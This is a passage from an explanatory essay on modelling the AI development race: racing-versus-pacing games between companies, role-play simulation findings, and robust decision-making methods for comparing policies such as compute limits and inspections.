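| Risk of disaster per year | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing |
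| 7.5 percent | 3.6 | 4.0 | Either |
| 12 percent | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both companies would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. Better safety research can change this. If it advanced at 90 percent of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 1 and 2 percent, and racing could not last even at a risk of 3 percent.

Pacing also depends on how soon a company finds out that its rival has sped up. With these numbers and a risk of 7.5 percent, pacing can last if new capabilities become visible within about 2.7 years. That limit shrinks to zero as the risk falls toward 5 percent. Outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, could make new capabilities visible sooner by reporting on models before release.

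### Why the games disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, information about rivals usually increases the danger, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it helps companies slow down. One reason is that Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. In the later game, companies can respond to each other, and each holds back because it knows the other would notice if it didn't.

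Faster news that a rival has stopped can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop only once and for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. In a second version of the model, each company thinks its rival might never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, companies may stop immediately or race to disaster. Somewhat faster news can then make immediate stopping impossible, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Still faster news makes immediate stopping possible again. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, while a larger one could make them better.

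Tan, in *The Suicide Region* (2025), reached the bleaker conclusion that both players race if a catastrophe would hurt them equally whoever caused it, because the harm then cancels out when each compares racing with waiting. This assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless, and the argument fails if one side's restraint leads the other to hold back, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Much of the disagreement about whether the United States and China could agree on a pause is about this assumption.

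Competition can slow companies down as well as speed them up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that companies release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage. But a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and if enough companies wait, too few enter the market. Which effect more competition has depends on whether the first company to release an AI mostly wins customers or mostly shows others what can go wrong.

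The length of the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that makes it lose everything. When the prize is near, developers as a group do better if all are safe, provided that p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behavior spreads without regulation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize unless it has a setback. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Regulation helps when p is between the two thresholds, has no effect above 78 percent, and lowers the developers' payoffs below 33 percent.

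When the prize is far off, safe developers do well without regulation, and Han and colleagues found cases in which encouraging risk would raise average payoffs. Because those payoffs go to the developers, a government that also cares about harm to bystanders should regulate at lower levels of risk than those payoffs alone would justify.

### When people play

All these games assume that players respond sensibly to risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this assumption with people. A safe move costs money and advances a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advances the player by 1.5 steps but makes a setback more likely. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader gets the prize. The experiment set the maximum risk of a setback at three levels, but players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not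 on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. If executives behave this way, evidence that AI is dangerous will slow them less than the thresholds for λ imply.

A role-playing exercise allows many more kinds of moves. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, they divide their research effort and take up to two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's AI. They can keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

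*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reported on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at effective altruism conferences. Players in the others came from existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies and four AI companies. Most of these games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

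Several patterns recurred:

- Companies raced each other and often neglected safety while telling governments how important it was.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly usually had at least one secret defector.

Facilitators asked almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns, and none did. Games went better when states coordinated, or when players paused development before AGI.

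### Why 43 games don't give a probability

The 43 games were not independent trials of the real world. If they had been, the absence of any delay would suggest that a developer would delay less than about 7 percent of the time. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also exchanged lessons along the way, so their impressions were not independent.

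Some patterns came partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so slow governments were a likely result. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when a team that delayed had no later chance to win. Players also risked only an afternoon of their time. People acting as China's government usually took safety seriously, but most players were from Europe and the United States, so this is better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of what China would do.

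In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models that played the race with safe and unsafe moves followed more extreme strategies than people did. Researchers could cheaply run thousands of games with such models, but the resulting frequencies, however precise, would describe the models rather than people.

Role-play is more useful for finding moves that a modeler has overlooked, and one game can be enough. In the TNO simulation, a nation never retaliates when its rival cuts off its chips. In role-play, players who faced defeat often retaliated, so a modeler has good reason to add retaliation but can't estimate its likelihood from the games.

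### What games leave out

Games deal with the problem that Lucas identified, but most of them omit the accumulation and delays that system dynamics handles best. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose only once, so nothing accumulates and no reaction can come late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes both a growing stock and a delay, but it covers only two equally capable companies, and safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever they do. It also leaves out AI that speeds up AI research. If a small lead in capability let a company develop faster, a rival would have less time to notice and respond, and pacing would be harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* moves toward a combined model by adding racing developers to a model of AI takeoff.

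Games also replace one strong assumption with another. Richardson described rivals who don't stop to think, while a Nash equilibrium describes rivals who calculate correctly and expect each other to do so. Real governments are somewhere in between. Where a game has two equilibria, as at a risk of 7.5 percent, even perfect calculation doesn't determine which one the rivals reach, and a leader's speech or a visible first step could decide it.

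Someone negotiating a limit on chips could use all three methods. Role-play would help find ways to cheat, and a game would show whether each side still gains by complying when it can cheat in those ways. A stock-and-flow model can then calculate how far ahead a cheater would get before anyone noticed. A company that secretly keeps growing at the data center's original 20 percent a year, while its rival only replaces worn-out chips, would be 20 percent ahead after one year and 44 percent ahead after two. Yearly inspections would therefore keep the possible lead to less than half of what inspections every two years would allow.

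## Comparing strategies across many runs

Yearly inspections of chip stocks leave a cheater a smaller lead than inspections every two years, whether the cheater's capacity grows 10 or 50 percent a year, so an official can rank the two schedules without knowing the growth rate. Analysts use two related methods, exploratory modeling and robust decision making, to look for choices like yearly inspections when nobody knows the right equations or parameters.

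### Runs as experiments

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) defines exploratory modeling as using computational experiments to reason about very uncertain systems. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) explains why such systems need different treatment. Engineers trust a simulated wind tunnel because they can check its results against real experiments, but nobody can stage a third world war several times to check a combat model. Without such a check, a run shows only what follows from one set of assumptions, and there is no good reason to rely on a single model.

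Bankes tells a cautionary tale about a military simulation that includes every detail that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code, takes so long to set up that analysts can try only a few cases, and becomes too complex for anyone to test thoroughly. Its owners eventually abandon it and start work on its successor. Bankes recommends several small models instead, each built to answer a particular question.

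The analyst then looks for an argument that holds in all the plausible models. One way is to test the less favored policy under the plausible assumptions that help it most and see whether it still loses. Another is to find one plausible run that refutes a common belief. Bankes considers this argument, rather than the output of any program, to be the result of the study.

### Searching for failures

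Robust decision making turns this approach into a procedure. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for "deep uncertainty," in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most plausible futures compared with the alternatives. They measure this by regret:

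regret = result of the best strategy in a given future − result of the chosen strategy in that future

The analyst picks a promising strategy, and a computer searches for futures in which that strategy has high regret. People then use those failures to design a better strategy, and the search starts again.

Lempert and colleagues tried the procedure on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. They used Wonderland, a small system dynamics model of population, income and nature. Kohring, in *Avoiding Chaos in Wonderland*, gives its equation for pollution:

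pollution = population × output per person × pollution per unit of output

Innovation reduces pollution per unit of output by a fixed percentage each year. If total pollution exceeds what nature can absorb, the environment deteriorates, which raises death rates and slows the economy. In Kohring's version, a world with a 1 percent annual cut looks healthy for about 90 years and then collapses. With the other parameters unchanged, it never collapses if the cut is at least about 3.85 percent a year.

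Lempert and colleagues divided the world of the Wonderland model into a rich North and a poorer South, and gave the model 43 inputs. They also let future governments respond to damage once they noticed it. They chose Wonderland because it was easy to change and could produce very different futures, which the more detailed models they examined could not do. They did not regard it as a forecast.

| Strategy | Where it fails |
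|---|---|
| Slight Speed-Up: pollution per unit of output falls one percentage point a year faster | The economy grows much faster than production gets cleaner |
| Crash Effort: it falls two points faster in the North and four in the South | The problem would have largely solved itself, so the effort is wasted |
| No Increase: from 2010, production gets cleaner as fast as the economy grows | Cleaner production is very expensive in the South |
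| Safety Valve: the same goal, but at a cost of at most 1 percent of output | A few futures with fast growth, high costs and people who are very vulnerable to pollution |

The Slight Speed-Up strategy did well in all three scenarios that another research group had used to argue for a change in society's values. But it failed badly after small changes to one of them, so testing it on only those three would have been misleading. Its success also depended on whose interests counted, since it had little regret when judged by living standards in the North but a great deal in many futures when judged by a measure that included the whole world and its environment.

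Safety Valve was the most robust of the four strategies. In a sample of 2,278 futures, it had high regret in 51. Lempert and colleagues then found the strategy that did best on average in those 51. They calculated that a government should prefer it to Safety Valve only if each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. At ten times, the 51 together would have a probability of about 19 percent. Officials therefore only have to agree on whether the probability of this group is above or below about one in five, not on a probability for every future. When the sample allowed for a sudden technological advance, the ratio fell to five and the threshold to about 12 percent.

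The failures also showed what the model was missing. In the future where Safety Valve did worst, pollution grew until epidemics struck the South. The best available strategy for that future prevented the epidemics by limiting pollution, but it devastated the South's economy. A public health policy might have helped, but the model did not include any. Lempert and colleagues made no recommendations about sustainability, partly because the model lacked such options. A search can find failures only among the futures and policies that somebody has put into the model.

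### Two rivals and two policies

Richardson's arms-race equations are simple enough to do such a comparison by hand. If two rivals are identical, their stocks of arms are always equal, and one equation describes both:

x′ = kx − ax + g

Here x is each side's stock, and k, a and g again stand for reaction strength, burden and grievance. If a is greater than k, the stocks settle at g/(a − k). With a = 1, g = 1 and k = 0.9, each side's stock settles at 10 units.

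Suppose diplomats can either resolve disputes, which halves g, or get both sides to react less strongly, which cuts k by 0.2. Halving g gives 0.5/0.1 = 5 units, while cutting k gives 1/0.3 = 3.3 units. But k is hard to measure, so the diplomats need to know how the two options compare at other values of k.

| True value of k | No policy | Halve grievance | Cut k by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
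| 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1.1 | No limit | No limit | 10 |
| 1.3 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Diplomats who think k is either 0.9 or 1.1 can choose the cut without finding out which. If k is below 0.8, halving the grievance works better, but the regret from choosing the cut is small (0.4 units when k is 0.5). When k is 1.1, the regret from halving the grievance instead has no limit. At 1.3 neither policy stops the race, although the cut reduces its eventual growth from 30 to 10 percent a year.

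The comparison also depends on when it is made. If k is 1.1 and both sides start with no arms, halving the grievance leaves them with fewer arms than the other policy does for the first seven years. A government that judged the policies after five years would therefore choose to halve the grievance, even though that policy eventually fails.

Changing the model's structure can change which strategy ranks best. Suppose neither side can verify that the other is reacting less, and suspicion doubles the grievance. If k is 0.9, the cut now leads to 2/0.3 = 6.7 units, which is worse than the 5 from resolving disputes. If k is 1.1, the cut leads to 20 units, which is far better than an endless race. The better strategy now depends on k, so the diplomats have to find out what k is or gamble.

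Cheating has a different effect. If only one side cuts its reaction and k is 0.9, the honest side ends up with 4.6 units and the cheater with 5.1, about the same as if they had resolved their disputes. If k is 1.1, the stocks grow for centuries before settling at 190 and 210 units. Trying more values of k in the original equation would not have revealed either problem.

### Why a share of runs is not a probability

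The share of runs in which a policy works depends on which values the modeler tries, so it is not the same as the policy's chance of success. The next table shows how often the two-rival model has no stable balance when every value of k within a range is equally common.

| Range of k | No policy | Cut k by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.1 | 17 percent | None |
| 0.5 to 1.3 | 38 percent | 13 percent |
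| 0.9 to 1.3 | 75 percent | 25 percent |

Every row uses the same equation and policy. In the TNO study of autonomous weapons, the share of runs with a race also depends on the sampled ranges.

Modelers who agree on an input's range can still get different results if they sample it differently. For example, the data center that adds 40 percent to its capacity each year shrinks if its chips last less than two and a half years. If a modeler draws lifetimes evenly from two to five years, capacity shrinks in 17 percent of runs. If the modeler instead draws the share of chips scrapped each year evenly from 20 to 50 percent, which covers the same lifetimes, capacity shrinks in 33 percent.

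Modelers also have to decide which parameters move together. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages. Its estimate of the correlation between defaults came from a short period of rising house prices, so simultaneous defaults looked very unlikely. The bundles failed together when prices fell. In an AI race, fear of a rival, secrecy and spending could rise together, and a sample that varies them independently will contain few futures in which they do.

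These choices can change both the percentages and which strategy looks best. Quinn and colleagues studied water shortages in the upper Colorado River basin in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020). They drew futures from the historical record, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a broad range covering all three. The ranking of water users by robustness differed between the samples. Treating all futures as equally likely is therefore an assumption too, even if the modeler makes it to stay neutral.

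The boundary between success and failure is more reliable than the share of runs that succeed, because it doesn't depend on the range the modeler samples. In the two-rival model, the cut stops the race if k is below 1.2. An official can then ask experts whether k could be 1.2 or higher. Boundaries are harder to see in large models. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios* cites a study that found 441 affordable ways for Europe to become carbon neutral. The paper proposes making such results usable with decision trees, which sort runs by a few simple conditions.

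### Four decisions about the AI race

**Slowing reactions.** A model can show how much less strongly rivals must react for a race to settle. It can also distinguish weaker reactions from later ones, which people easily confuse. In the version of Richardson's model with delays, cutting the reaction strength k from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the longest safe delay only from ten months to eleven. If governments also agreed to wait a year before responding to each other's new AI systems, that delay could undo the benefit of reacting less strongly. No such model can show whether frightened governments would keep either agreement.

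**Shortening the delay before regulation.** In the small model of growth and regulation, capacity can't settle if regulators take longer than 1/a years to react, where a is the rate at which unregulated capacity feeds its own growth. If a is between 0.25 and 1 per year, this limit is between one and four years. A delay of nine months is short enough for the whole range, provided the rules are strict enough, but cutting a six-year delay to five years still leaves it too long. The model can thus give legislators a target, but it can't show whether a law passed in nine months would be any good.

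**Limiting compute.** The effect of a compute limit depends on whether extra AI researchers can make up for scarce chips. Depending on the estimate, automating 99 percent of research with a fixed number of chips raises research output ninefold or not at all. A modeler can compare a fixed limit in both cases with one that tightens when software improves faster than a stated pace. Like Safety Valve, the adjustable limit responds to what people learn, so it may do acceptably in both cases. But it works only if somebody can measure software progress, and companies now keep much of that information secret. A model without rivals also can't show whether chips would go to a country that ignores the limit, or whether a limit would make companies more careful.

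**Getting better measurements.** A measurement helps with a decision if some possible result would change the decision. Diplomats who can verify a cut in k gain nothing from learning whether k is 0.9 or 1.1, because they should choose the cut either way. But if suspicion doubles the grievance, the right policy depends on which value is correct. A model can also estimate the harm from waiting. With k at 1.1 and 10 units of arms on each side, each stock grows to 14 during two years of further study. The model can't show the value of measuring something the modeler left out.

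### Tests before a model informs a decision

A model can pass these tests without predicting dates, but it must support the particular comparison the official wants to make.

1. **Name the decision and the options first.** Edmonds and Gershenson warn against using a model for a purpose other than the one for which its makers tested it. Wilmes and van Waas left out diplomacy, for example, so their model can't compare an arms buildup with negotiation.

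2. **List the assumptions, including those inside borrowed numbers.** A Dutch institute once calculated that power lines caused about half a case of childhood leukemia a year. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind the figure, according to Saltelli and colleagues. The most doubtful ones came before the calculation began, such as the assumption that power lines cause leukemia at all.

3. **Vary the uncertain parameters together, then change the disputed equations.** Saltelli and colleagues compare testing one parameter at a time to shaking one ladder of a scaffold. Varying the parameters won't reveal an error in the equations, as the example of unverifiable promises showed.

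4. **Repeat the comparison with different ranges.** If the best policy changes, the first result came partly from the sampling. The official then needs evidence about the ranges, not more runs.

5. **Check the model against whatever records exist.** *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* notes that accuracy matters less when people use models to explore. That is reasonable for a date in 2040. But if a model gets past reactions to export controls badly wrong, officials have little reason to trust its comparison of new ones.

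6. **Pay an opponent of the favored policy to find where it fails.** People who like a result tend to stop looking for problems. The opponent should be free to add equations and options, because the worst failure may lie outside the original model.

7. **Decide in advance what would change the policy, and who will watch for it.** A strategy that adapts is only as good as its warning signs. If the sign is a company's internal data, the government needs access to those data before it adopts the strategy.
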